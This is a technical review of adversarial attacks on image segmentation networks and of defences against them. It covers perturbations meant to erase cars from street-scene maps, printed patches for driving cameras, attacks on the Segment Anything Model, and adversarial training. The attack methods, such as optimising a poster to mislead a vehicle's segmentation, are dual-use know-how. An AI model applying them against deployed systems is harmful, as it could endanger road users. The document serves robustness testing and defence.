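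Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested whether these connections also help an attacker. They use two masks that do not overlap. M marks the pixels the attacker may change, and F marks those whose labels should change:

minimise Σ over F of CE( f(x + M ⊙ δ)ᵢ, tᵢ ) + Σ outside F of CE( f(x + M ⊙ δ)ᵢ, ŷᵢ )

The target tᵢ is the nearest background label, and ŷᵢ is the network's label on the clean image. In the main experiment, Nakka and Salzmann changed only static surroundings such as roads and buildings, aiming to erase moving objects such as cars. They used 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the area. They then required a minimum distance between the changed pixels and any moving object. The table gives the share of object pixels that received the target label in images of 1024 by 512 pixels.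 Each attack stopped once this share reached 90%.

| Network | No minimum | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN, dilated filters | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet, attention | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet, pooling | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet, attention | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

FCN, DANet, PSPNet and PSANet share the same backbone, so the differences between them probably come from how they use context. The range of that context explains the table better than accuracy does, since DRN was slightly less accurate than FCN (64% mIoU against 66%) but easier to attack from 50 pixels away. Nakka and Salzmann instead conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to these attacks. SegFormer also relies on attention but resisted the query attacks better than PSPNet did, so attention does not make every attack easier.

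Nakka and Salzmann also optimised the location of the perturbation. They divided the background into patches and added a penalty, Σ‖Mₜ ⊙ δ‖₂ over the patches t, which pushes the perturbation to zero in most of them. They then kept the patches with the largest remaining perturbation and optimised again. With 5% of the background available, the attack changed 44% of the object pixels for PSANet, 21% for PSPNet and 1% for FCN. The paper lists identical figures for FCN and PSANet on Pascal VOC at all four patch budgets. This looks like a copying error, so the Pascal VOC results are not reliable confirmation.

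A third attack used a single universal patch, trained on 100 images and placed at the centre of 400 others, with the aim of changing every label. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of PSANet's labels, 11% of PSPNet's and 4% of FCN's. A patch covering 9% changed 90%, 83% and 18%. Up to half of the FCN labels changed by the larger patch may belong to pixels under the patch itself.

These experiments do not show that a sticker would work on a street. The universal patch changed pixel values by up to 77 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is easy to see. It also modified the existing pixels, whereas a real sticker would cover what is behind it.

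### Printed patches in driving scenes

A printed patch looks different in every frame because distance, angle and light vary. Attackers prepare for this with expectation over transformation, which optimises the patch P for its average effect under random changes:

maximise over P the average over x and T of L( f(paste(x, T(P))), y )

T is a random change of size, angle or brightness, and the function "paste" puts the altered patch into the image x.

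Nesti and colleagues carried out the best-known physical test on driving scenes. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), they optimised patches against ICNet, a fast segmentation network, and printed one as a 1 by 2 metre poster. They also built patches for specific scenes in the driving simulator CARLA. The patches reduced accuracy, but much less in the real world.

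Other surveys describe the outcome differently. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) states that the poster hid the target object. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that training with random transformations made the patches more effective both in CARLA and in the real world, but that patches did not corrupt segmentation networks as easily as they do classifiers and detectors. The poster could hide the object in one scene and still have a weak effect on average.

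Printing can shift the colours of a patch, and a real camera adds blur and noise that a simulator may not reproduce. A printed patch may also take up too little of the image to have much effect. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a poster 1 metre wide and 2 metres high, 20 metres away, covers 50 by 100 pixels, or 0.24% of a full-size Cityscapes image. The smallest universal patch that Nakka and Salzmann tested covered 1%, and it changed no more than 4% of the labels for any network except PSANet.

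Attacking with a patch is easier when the patch is attached to the target object. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a patch, optimised entirely in simulation, that made a network label a real cylinder as a cube. The test used 100 photographs, showing ten arrangements of simple shapes from ten angles each. It shows that such a patch can still work after printing, but plain shapes on a table are much simpler than traffic scenes.

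*Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguises the patch as a manhole cover, which drivers expect to see on a road. It targets both segmentation and depth estimation, but its physical validation took place in a simulator. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines whether a patch made for one driving network also fools others, which matters because an attacker rarely knows which network a car uses.

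Even a patch that reliably changes the segmentation map may not change what the car does. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) points out that most attacks consider only one component of the driving system, and that nobody had yet studied whether the errors reach later stages. A car that also uses radar or tracks objects over several frames might still brake for a pedestrian missing from the segmentation map.

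### Segmenters that take a prompt

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), released by Meta in 2023, outlines the object a user indicates with a prompt, such as a click. An image encoder turns the picture into an embedding, a large array of numbers, and a small decoder combines the embedding with the prompt to produce a mask. As *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (2025) notes, the mask has no class label, so an attacker cannot aim for a wrong class. *Attack-SAM* (2023) instead used PGD to make the mask disappear or to produce a mask of the attacker's choice.

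The attacker usually has to alter the image before the user clicks. *Attack-SAM* reports some success with clicks that were not used to optimise the attack, but according to *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026), attacks designed for fixed prompts lose much of their effect when the prompt varies. Users can also click again. If an attack defeats 90% of clicks and the outcomes are independent, a user who tries three times still gets a mask in 27% of cases (1 − 0.9³). Testers should therefore try many prompts on each image and count how often every prompt fails.

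One remedy is to optimise the perturbation for many possible clicks. The attack in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (Shen, Li and Wang, 2024) hides an object from SAM wherever the user clicks within a chosen region and leaves the rest of the image unaffected. It also transforms the image's frequency spectrum during optimisation so that the perturbation transfers better to models the attacker cannot access.

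*Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) avoids prompts altogether by attacking the encoder E:

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Every prompt uses the same embedding, so a single attack can degrade the output for all of them. *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (2023) also attacks only the encoder, but aims to make the masks resemble those of another image.

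The distance between embeddings is an imperfect surrogate loss because the decoder may ignore some of the change in the embedding. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) adds that researchers have barely verified whether such attacks also work on models built from SAM's encoder.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAM Meets UAP*, found that an approach that works for single images failed to produce a universal pattern, meaning one pattern that works on all images. They instead train the pattern so that the encoder represents slightly altered versions of it similarly, but represents ordinary images differently. DarkSAM, a later universal attack, changes both the pixels and the frequency content of an image to stop SAM from finding objects.

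Some of these attacks fail on newer models. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) argues that attacks on SAM do not apply directly to SAM2, because it has a new architecture and also segments video. The 2026 paper on promptable concept segmentation attributes the failure to the consistent content of consecutive frames. Its own attack uses one pattern meant to work across frames, prompt types and individual prompts.

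### Matching the attacker to the deployment

The tester should give the simulated attacker the abilities that a real one would have.

| Deployment | What the attacker can do | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Product built on a public model | Compute gradients and edit each image | White-box attack on each image |
| Online service | Send images and read the labels | Query attack with a stated limit, and transfer from several backbones |
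| Fixed camera with an exposed video link | Add one pattern to every frame | Universal perturbation, tested on later footage |
| Vehicle camera | Place objects in the scene | Printed patch at several distances, angles and times of day |
| Tool that takes prompts | Edit the image before the user sees it | Encoder attack, tested with many prompts |

A model that withstands an attack with limited access may still be easy to fool. In the SegTrans tests, PSPNet with a ResNet101 backbone kept an mIoU of 42.6% when the attack used a surrogate with a MobileNet backbone. When the surrogate also used ResNet101, the same attack reduced its mIoU to 1.1%. Similarly, if a poster fails from the tested positions, it might work from others, or a different poster might work. A query attack that fails might have succeeded with a better starting pattern.

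Testers who own the model can get stronger evidence by using its gradients while keeping the attacker's other limits. To test a vehicle camera, for example, they can optimise a patch directly against the deployed network, but only within the area a real poster would cover. If this attack also fails in simulation, a printed poster made without gradients is less likely to succeed.

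## Which findings about image classifiers hold for segmentation networks

Most segmentation networks use an image classifier as their backbone, so they might respond to attacks as classifiers do. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested this in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, using eight architectures, 346 photographs from Pascal VOC and 500 Cityscapes scenes. Their attack budgets ranged from 0.25 to 32 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They measured robustness by the IoU ratio, a network's IoU under attack divided by its IoU on clean images. For example, a network whose IoU drops from 70% to 35% has a ratio of 50%.

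The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and an iterated version of it, each in an untargeted form and in a form that targets the class the network considers least likely. The iterated attacks changed each pixel value by 1 per step and took the number of steps from a rule developed for classifiers: 2 steps at a budget of 1, 5 at 4 and 10 at 8. These attacks are weak compared with those in recent evaluations, which run for 300 iterations, so later work has to confirm the results.

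### Model size

Arnab and colleagues cite experiments on small images in which the classifiers with the fewest parameters were the easiest to fool. If this held for segmentation, the lightweight networks in phones and vehicles would be the easiest to attack. The table shows the IoU ratio of five Cityscapes networks under the untargeted iterated attack, calculated from the paper's IoU values.

| Network | Size of parameters | Clean IoU | Ratio, ε = 1 | Ratio, ε = 2 | Ratio, ε = 8 |
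|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Net | 1.5 MB | 53.4% | 42% | 27% | 11% |
| ICNet | 30.1 MB | 56.5% | 55% | 40% | 13% |
| PSPNet | 260.2 MB | 74.4% | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| FCN8s | 512.5 MB | 62.1% | 50% | 31% | 9% |
| Dilated-Net | 512.6 MB | 62.3% | 50% | 29% | 8% |

E-Net is about as robust as Dilated-Net, which has 341 times as many parameters. ICNet retains the largest fraction of its clean IoU at all three attack budgets, but PSPNet still has a higher IoU under attack because its clean IoU is higher.

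This comparison does not refute the classifier finding, because the five networks differ in design as well as size. The classifier experiments enlarged a single design by adding filters to each layer. E-Net, ICNet and PSPNet use residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. FCN8s and Dilated-Net use VGG, an older backbone without such connections. The backbone seems to matter more than size. On Pascal VOC at ε = 8, FCN8s kept an IoU of 14.2% with a ResNet backbone (162.9 MB) and 10.0% with the larger VGG backbone (513.0 MB).

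Arnab and colleagues also report that Dilated-Net is slightly more robust without its "Context" module, a set of extra layers that improves clean accuracy. Their tables only partly support this, because the full network had a higher IoU under the untargeted iterated attack on Pascal VOC at every budget from 2 upwards.

A much larger comparison, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), covers 76 segmentation models and finds only a weak link between parameter count and robustness. Mask2Former, with far fewer parameters, withstood attacks better than InternImage. However, SegFormer and InternImage did resist some attacks when they had large backbones, which is consistent with the classifier studies. Size may therefore improve robustness within one design, but it is a poor basis for choosing between designs.

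### Single-step attacks

Iterated attacks usually do more damage to a classifier than a single gradient sign step. The same was true of segmentation on Pascal VOC, but not on Cityscapes at large budgets. The next table shows PSPNet's IoU ratio under the two untargeted attacks.

| Budget ε | VOC, single step | VOC, iterated | Cityscapes, single step | Cityscapes, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.5% | 21.7% | 48.8% | 22.0% |
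| 8 | 38.5% | 10.3% | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| 16 | 35.2% | 6.9% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| 32 | 27.9% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 5.8% |

Arnab and colleagues suspect that the dataset is the cause, because street scenes vary less than the photographs in Pascal VOC. The query attacks with coloured stripes are consistent with this explanation, because they also did more damage on Cityscapes than on the varied images of ADE20K.

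The step rule probably helps explain why the iterated attack is weaker than the single-step attack at ε = 32. A single step moves every value by the full budget. The iterated attack takes 36 steps of size 1, so a value reaches the limit only if at least 34 of them go in the same direction, and most values will stop short of it. The single-step perturbation lies within the same budget, so the iterated attack's weaker result shows that its search failed to find the best perturbation. It does not show that single steps are a good test on Cityscapes, because at ε = 4 PSPNet kept more than twice as much IoU under the single-step attack as under the iterated one.

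### Transfer between scales

Single-step perturbations transfer between classifiers better than iterated ones, and Arnab and colleagues found the same for segmentation. They also found that processing an image at several sizes hinders attacks. This matters more for segmentation networks, many of which use several sizes to recognise both large and small objects. For example, DeepLab v2 runs the same network on the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its resolution and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel.

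The table shows IoU ratios on Pascal VOC at ε = 8 for the iterated attack that targets the least likely class. The columns give the resolution at which the researchers computed the perturbation.

| Network tested | Computed at 50% | Computed at 100% | Computed at all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab v2 at 50% | 18.0% | 96.9% | 20.0% |
| DeepLab v2 at 100% | 100.0% | 15.5% | 16.8% |
| DeepLab v2, all three | 99.6% | 91.9% | 21.5% |
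| FCN8s with ResNet | 99.4% | 80.3% | 74.1% |

A perturbation computed at half resolution did no harm at full resolution, although the network's weights were the same. Convolutional networks are not invariant to scale, so their internal features change when the image is resized. Resizing can also erase the perturbation. If an attack adds 8 to two pixels in a block of four and subtracts 8 from the other two, averaging the block into one pixel cancels the change.

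The attacker can overcome this by computing the gradient at all three scales at once. The full-resolution network then keeps 16.8% of its IoU, almost as little as under a direct attack. Multiscale processing therefore protects mainly against attackers who don't account for it. Under direct single-step attacks, the multiscale network kept 53.1% of its IoU and the full-resolution network kept 37.7%. This gap of 15 percentage points shrank to 6 under the stronger iterated attack.

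Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, compared transfer in classifiers and segmentation networks. On classifiers, more attack iterations improve transfer at first and then harm it, because the perturbation overfits to the surrogate model. They saw this overfitting on every classifier they attacked when they ran many iterations. On segmentation networks, overfitting depended on the backbone. Perturbations computed on PSPNet with ResNet50 began to overfit after about five iterations, while those computed on FCN8s with VGG16 had not done so after 10,000.

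Transfer remained limited even without overfitting. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the different scales at which networks process objects, so they resize the image and its label map at random in each iteration. The next table shows the mIoU that remains on Pascal VOC after an attack with a perturbation budget of about 7.7/255.

| Surrogate | Target | No attack | Fixed scale | Random scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
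| FCN8s, VGG16 | PSPNet, ResNet50 | 78.6% | 29.8% | 12.2% |
| FCN8s, VGG16 | DeepLabV3, ResNet101 | 80.6% | 41.2% | 23.7% |
| PSPNet, ResNet50 | FCN8s, VGG16 | 69.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| PSPNet, ResNet50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet50 | 78.2% | 6.6% | 2.6% |

Random resizing cut the remaining mIoU by 42–61%. The two networks in the last row share a backbone, and the attack transfers well between them even at a fixed scale. Poor transfer from one fixed-scale attack is therefore not evidence of robustness.

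### Random input transformations

Some defences for classifiers randomly alter each image before the network processes it, to try to disrupt the perturbation. Arnab and colleagues tested four such transformations on multiscale DeepLab v2: JPEG compression of random quality, blur of random strength, random colour changes, and conversion to greyscale with random weights for the colour channels. None changed the IoU on clean images by more than about 2%. All four seemed to help against an iterated attack that did not account for the transformation.

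They then gave the attacker knowledge of the defence by using expectation over transformation, the method behind printed patches. Each step follows the average gradient over random transformations T:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ᵗ⁾ − α · sign( average over T of ∇ₓ L(f(T(x⁽ᵗ⁾)), t) ) )

In the loss, t is the least likely class at each pixel. The researchers averaged over ten samples per step. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore compressed the image as usual when computing the loss, but treated the compression as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient.

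The following IoU values are for Pascal VOC at ε = 8. Without any transformation, the standard attack left an IoU of 15.5%.

| Transformation | Standard attack | Attack averaged over the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 47.7% | 19.7% |
| Blur | 43.5% | 18.4% |
| Colour changes | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Random grey | 25.2% | 13.6% |

JPEG compression appeared to add 32 points of IoU, but only about 4 remained once the attacker averaged the gradients. Even those 4 points are doubtful, because the attack designed for JPEG had not found the most damaging perturbation. An attack that averaged over colour changes and made no allowance for JPEG left the JPEG-protected network with only 17.2%.

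Hiding the choice of transformation from the attacker gives uneven protection. Perturbations designed for JPEG left an IoU of 50.0% when the network used random grey instead, but those designed for random grey left only 17.4% when it used JPEG. An attacker who does not know the transformation could try several. Averaging can also strengthen an attack on an undefended network. The perturbations designed for JPEG reduced its IoU to 11.6%, compared with 15.5% for the standard attack.

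These results agree with those for classifiers, where attackers who took the transformations into account defeated several published defences.

### Why a CRF can hide a network's weakness

Many segmentation networks of that period ended in a dense CRF, which encourages pixels that are close together or similar in colour to take the same label. CRF-RNN, which adds such a layer to FCN8s, was much more robust to untargeted attacks than FCN8s alone, but the CRF's smoothing was not the cause. Arnab and colleagues had expected the smoothing to help because adversarial noise often varies sharply from pixel to pixel.

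An image has too many possible label maps for exact inference in a dense CRF, so these networks use an approximation called mean-field inference:

1. The network gives each pixel i a score f(k, i) for each class k, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities Qᵢ(k).
2. Each pixel adds support from the other pixels to its original scores. The support for class k is the sum of their current probabilities for k, weighted by how near and how similar in colour they are.
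3. A softmax turns the new totals into new probabilities.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat several times.

With wᵢⱼ for the weight between two pixels, the update is

Qᵢ(k) ∝ exp( f(k, i) + Σ over j of wᵢⱼ Qⱼ(k) )

Suppose that road scores one point above pavement at every pixel in a region, and that each pixel's weights add up to 3. The probability of road starts at 0.73. After one update, road leads by 1 + 3 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 2.4 points, which gives a probability of 0.92. The next two updates give 0.97 and 0.98. These increases come from neighbouring pixels reinforcing each other, not from any new information about the image.

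The cross-entropy gradient for the correct class's final score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class, so it falls from 0.27 to 0.02 in this example. Since a sign step ignores the gradient's overall size, the attack is probably weaker because the gradient shrinks more at some pixels than at others. If a pixel in the middle of the road has p = 0.999 and one at its edge has p = 0.6, the edge pixel's gradient is 400 times as large. The attack then mostly targets edge pixels and barely changes the predictions for the rest of the road.

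Arnab and colleagues measured an average confidence of 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN8s. When they widened the CRF's filters to smooth the output more, robustness rose and fell with the confidence of the predictions rather than increasing with the smoothing. Giving one of the smoothing terms more weight did tend to increase robustness, but this may also have raised confidence. The effect resembles that of defensive distillation, which made classifiers more confident but which better attacks later defeated.

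Two further tests exposed the gradient masking. The first used targeted attacks, where the gradient depends on the probability of the target class instead. If that is the least likely class, the gradient is large at every pixel, however confident the network is. CRF-RNN was no more robust than FCN8s to these attacks. In the second test, single-step perturbations computed on FCN8s did more damage to CRF-RNN than perturbations computed through the CRF itself, although the latter attack had full access to the model.

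DeepLab v2 gave the same results with a CRF added after training, so the effect does not depend on training the CRF and the network together. To test a model with a mean-field CRF, a tester should compute perturbations both through the CRF and on the network without it, add a targeted attack, and score the final output each time. Testers can check a tagger with a CRF layer in a similar way, by attacking the word scores alone.

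### Transformers and foundation models

Arnab and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* adds transformers and attacks each model with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 iterations, taking the worst mIoU. At 8/255, almost all models failed completely, so their designs could not be usefully compared. The benchmark therefore also runs attacks that limit the perturbation's overall length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) instead of its largest entry. Under this limit, models with higher clean accuracy tended to be more robust. Transformer backbones showed a clear advantage in handling ordinary image faults such as blur, noise and fog, rather than in resisting attacks.

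*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (2025) reports that SegFormer, a transformer, was more robust than the convolutional DeepLabV3+ to an attack that took a single gradient sign step on Cityscapes images. The accuracy of some SegFormer models fell to about 80% of its clean value, then barely changed as the perturbation budget grew. This may mean that the attack stalled, so an iterated attack is needed to confirm the result.

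Results under stronger attacks do not consistently favor transformer or convolutional backbones. Matyasko and colleagues tested two adversarially trained models on ADE20K, one with a transformer backbone (Segmenter) and one with a convolutional backbone (UPerNet with ConvNeXt). Under 300 iterations of TsallisPGD at 8/255, pixel accuracy was 34.0% for the transformer and 27.5% for the convolutional model, while mIoU was nearly the same, at 7.6% and 7.1%. At 4/255, the convolutional model was slightly ahead on both measures. Because this comparison covers only one pair of models, which also differ in their decoders, it does not establish which type of backbone is more robust.

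There is less evidence for foundation models, which learn general image features that other systems reuse. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) attacked the features of DINOv2, which can be used for both classification and segmentation, and the resulting segmentation masks were completely wrong. The paper's defence adds secret inputs to the model and greatly improves performance under attack on both tasks, but the attack in that test did not account for them. The experiments with JPEG and blur show how much such a test can overstate a defence's effectiveness.

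### The claim of inherent robustness

Arnab and colleagues used the phrase "inherently robust" to compare segmentation networks with one another. They recommended DeepLab v2 for safety-critical systems because it withstood their attacks better than the other networks. Several papers wrongly credit them with showing that segmentation networks in general are inherently robust.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) write in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that past work shows segmentation to be inherently more robust than classification, citing Arnab and colleagues and the Houdini paper. In their later work on SegPGD, Gu and colleagues describe a narrower belief, that segmentation networks resist attacks computed on other networks. That belief was based on perturbations made at a single scale, and results with random resizing weakened it.

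The broader claim depended on attacks with very few steps. The next table compares the mIoU that PSPNet retained on Cityscapes in two studies. At the budgets shown, the attack by Arnab and colleagues took only one or two steps.

| Attack | No attack | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnab and colleagues, one or two steps | 74.4% | 58.5% | 52.9% | 40.2% |
| Matyasko and colleagues, cross-entropy, 300 steps | 68.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
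| Matyasko and colleagues, TsallisPGD, 300 steps | 68.6% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The two studies used different backbones and image sizes, but these differences are unlikely to explain a drop from 40.2% to 1.0%. Most of the drop occurs with plain cross-entropy, so a longer and better search accounts for more of it than the pixel-weighted losses do. Matyasko and colleagues say it is a mistake to believe that segmentation is inherently more robust. Halmosi and colleagues found that most leading robust segmentation models were far more sensitive than earlier tests had suggested.

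*On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* argues that segmentation models must be as vulnerable as classifiers because they use the same backbones. This is weaker evidence than the attacks themselves, because a shared backbone makes it likely that an attacker can change the predicted class of some pixels, but not that one perturbation can change the predicted class of every pixel.

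### Why changing every pixel can still be harder

The smallest perturbation that makes a segmentation network mislabel every pixel in an image is at least as large as the smallest one that makes it mislabel a given pixel, because any perturbation that makes it mislabel every pixel also makes it mislabel that one.

Mao and colleagues try to quantify the extra difficulty. They treat each pixel as a separate task and measure vulnerability by the size of the gradient of the average loss. If the gradients of M pixels are independent, equal in size and have a mean of zero, they partly cancel, and the size of their average is proportional to 1/√M. For a map of 524,288 pixels, the gradient would be 724 times smaller than for a single pixel.

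Pixels in an image are not independent, however, and their formula also covers correlated gradients. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, it becomes

√( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M )

As M grows, this approaches √ρ instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.01, the reduction for the same map is tenfold instead of 724-fold. Neighbouring pixels of the same road or car are probably much more strongly correlated.

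The analysis also holds only for very small perturbations, and it concerns the average loss, which can rise without changing more labels. Mao and colleagues justify assuming that the gradients have zero mean by saying that the model has converged, but training drives the gradient with respect to the weights towards zero, not the gradient with respect to the image. Their experiment on a Cityscapes network did find smaller gradients when they included more pixels. This supports the idea that pixels' gradients partly cancel, but it does not mean that an attacker who takes hundreds of steps will fail.

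On ordinary networks, the extra difficulty mostly means more computing time for the attacker. ALMAProx, for example, needed hundreds of iterations but only tiny perturbations to ruin Cityscapes maps. Whether a segmentation network is harder to attack than a comparable classifier is a separate question. To test this fairly, researchers would need to build both on the same backbone, train them in the same way and attack both until more iterations stopped helping. They would also have to state how many wrong pixels count as equivalent to one wrong image label.

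The number of pixels also makes defence harder. Matyasko and colleagues point out that a defender who wants a fully reliable map has to keep every pixel correct under every perturbation within the budget.

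## Defending structured models by training and detection

Adversarial training attacks a model throughout its training and teaches it to give the correct output anyway. Detection leaves the model unchanged and tries to recognise attacked inputs. For structured outputs, research on both has concentrated on segmentation. (Retraining parsers and taggers on attacked sentences brought mostly modest gains.)

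### The objective and its cost

With θ for the network's weights, adversarial training solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on one training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images, with the loss averaged over the data (E). Because the weights keep changing, training has to run a new attack on every batch. An attack with k steps needs k passes through the network before the pass that updates the weights, so training takes about k + 1 times as much computation as usual. That is six times as much for five steps, and 301 times as much for the 300 steps of a thorough evaluation. Training therefore has to use much weaker attacks than testing does.

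Segmentation networks learn less from weak attacks than classifiers do. Croce and colleagues note that 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with a two-step attack are enough to produce a robust ImageNet classifier. When they trained a segmentation network on Pascal VOC for 50 epochs with two steps, starting from an ordinary classifier, it kept only 2.6% pixel accuracy under attacks of size 4/255. Gu and colleagues say that single-step methods, developed to reduce the computation needed to train classifiers, do not work well for segmentation because one step makes the network misclassify too few pixels.

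A short attack cannot change the predicted label of every pixel in an image, so the pixels it targets affect which errors the network learns to resist. The main training methods differ in which pixels they target, how many clean images they mix in, and which weights they start from.

### DDC-AT

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020), in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, attribute this loss to pixels whose label changes under attack, because the network has to fit two very different versions of the same pixel. To avoid the loss, their method, DDC-AT, handles these pixels separately until they become more stable.

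During training, the network has three branches on a shared backbone. A mask branch predicts which pixels of a clean image would change label under attack. Those pixels go to an auxiliary branch, while the main branch handles the remaining clean pixels and every pixel of the attacked images. To train the mask branch, the method compares the network's labels before and after a three-step attack with a budget of 7.65 on the 0 to 255 scale. Half of each batch is clean and half is attacked.

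As training proceeds, fewer pixels change label, and almost all pixels move to the main branch. The other two branches are then unnecessary, so the finished network is no slower than an ordinary one. However, training takes at least four times as much computation as ordinary training, because the comparison requires an attack on every image, including those that enter the batch clean.

The table shows the mIoU that Xu and colleagues report for PSPNet. "Standard" is adversarial training with the same attack and half-clean batches, but without the extra branches.

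| Training | Pascal VOC, no attack | Pascal VOC, six steps | Cityscapes, no attack | Cityscapes, six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 5.4% | 74.6% | 2.1% |
| Standard | 74.3% | 27.9% | 69.0% | 25.8% |
| DDC-AT | 76.0% | 33.8% | 71.7% | 28.7% |

DDC-AT recovered about half or more of the clean accuracy that standard adversarial training lost. Its advantage under attack is less certain on Pascal VOC, where the standard deviation between training runs was 3.2 points for standard adversarial training and 4.0 for DDC-AT.

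Xu and colleagues treated six attack steps as close to the worst case, because using 10 or 20 changed the average mIoU by no more than 2.5 points. But when Gu and colleagues attacked the released PSPNet for Pascal VOC with PGD, its mIoU fell from 28.5% after 10 steps to 19.0% after 20 and 10.5% after 100.

### SegPGD-AT

Gu and colleagues change the attack instead of adding branches. They split each batch in half, attack one half with SegPGD and train on the sum of the clean and adversarial losses. Since they attack only half of the images, training takes about 2.5 times as much compute as usual with three attack steps and about 4.5 times as much with seven.

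In a three-step attack, SegPGD gives a misclassified pixel no weight at the first step, a fifth of the weight of a correctly classified pixel at the second, and half at the third. The next table compares SegPGD with ordinary PGD as the training attack, using PSPNet and a budget of 8/255. It shows mIoU on clean images and after 100 steps of PGD.

| Training | Pascal VOC, no attack | Pascal VOC, 100 steps | Cityscapes, no attack | Cityscapes, 100 steps |
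|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, three steps | 75.9% | 10.5% | 71.9% | 13.0% |
| PGD, three steps | 74.5% | 13.9% | 71.3% | 4.0% |
| SegPGD, three steps | 75.4% | 14.5% | 71.0% | 13.0% |
| PGD, seven steps | 75.0% | 17.0% | 69.9% | 22.8% |
| SegPGD, seven steps | 74.5% | 19.2% | 70.2% | 23.1% |

The number of attack steps used in training mattered more than the attack's loss. Going from three to seven steps of SegPGD added about 5 points of mIoU under attack on Pascal VOC and 10 on Cityscapes. Replacing PGD with SegPGD made a large difference only on Cityscapes with three steps. With seven steps, it added 2.3 points on Pascal VOC and 0.3 on Cityscapes. Under strong attacks, three-step SegPGD training did much better than DDC-AT for DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC (18.2% against 11.0%) but only matched it for PSPNet on Cityscapes, although Gu and colleagues describe their method as far better in general.

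Training on half-clean batches may be a more serious weakness than the choice of attack. Halmosi and colleagues tested models trained this way against a wider set of attacks, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

### Starting from a robust classifier

The backbone of a segmentation network usually starts with the weights of an ImageNet classifier. Croce and colleagues use an adversarially trained classifier instead, and many such classifiers are free to download. The decoder still starts from random weights. They call the method PIR-AT, for "Pre-trained ImageNet Robust" adversarial training.

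They then train the whole network with two or five steps of PGD at 4/255. According to Halmosi and colleagues, every image in their batches is attacked. The loss is plain cross-entropy, because the losses that Croce and colleagues designed for their attacks did not improve training. An attacker benefits from a loss that ignores badly misclassified pixels, but training has to correct those pixels.

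The following results are from Croce and colleagues, who tested a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone on Pascal VOC. They used an attack ensemble, which runs several attacks on each image and keeps the most damaging results. The cost column shows the number of epochs times k + 1, scaled so that 50 epochs of ordinary training equal 1.

| Starting classifier | Steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean mIoU | Accuracy, 4/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | mIoU, 8/255 |
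|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3 | 77.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 75.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18 | 76.3% | 86.5% | 44.1% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6 | 73.1% | 86.7% | 65.3% | 28.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 75.2% | 88.6% | 71.7% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36 | 75.5% | 88.6% | 71.5% | 35.1% |

Training for 50 epochs from a robust classifier achieved about as much as 300 epochs from an ordinary one, hence the claim that the method is up to six times faster. This comparison excludes the training of the robust classifier itself, which is also needed if no suitable one is available.

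Croce and colleagues write that making a model robust reduces its clean performance only slightly. Their results on Pascal VOC support this more clearly than those on the more varied ADE20K. On ADE20K, a model trained with five-step PIR-AT for 128 epochs reached a clean mIoU of 31.7%, compared with 36.4% for a model that had no real robustness after two-step training. Under attack at 4/255, the PIR-AT model had 55.5% accuracy and 17.2% mIoU.

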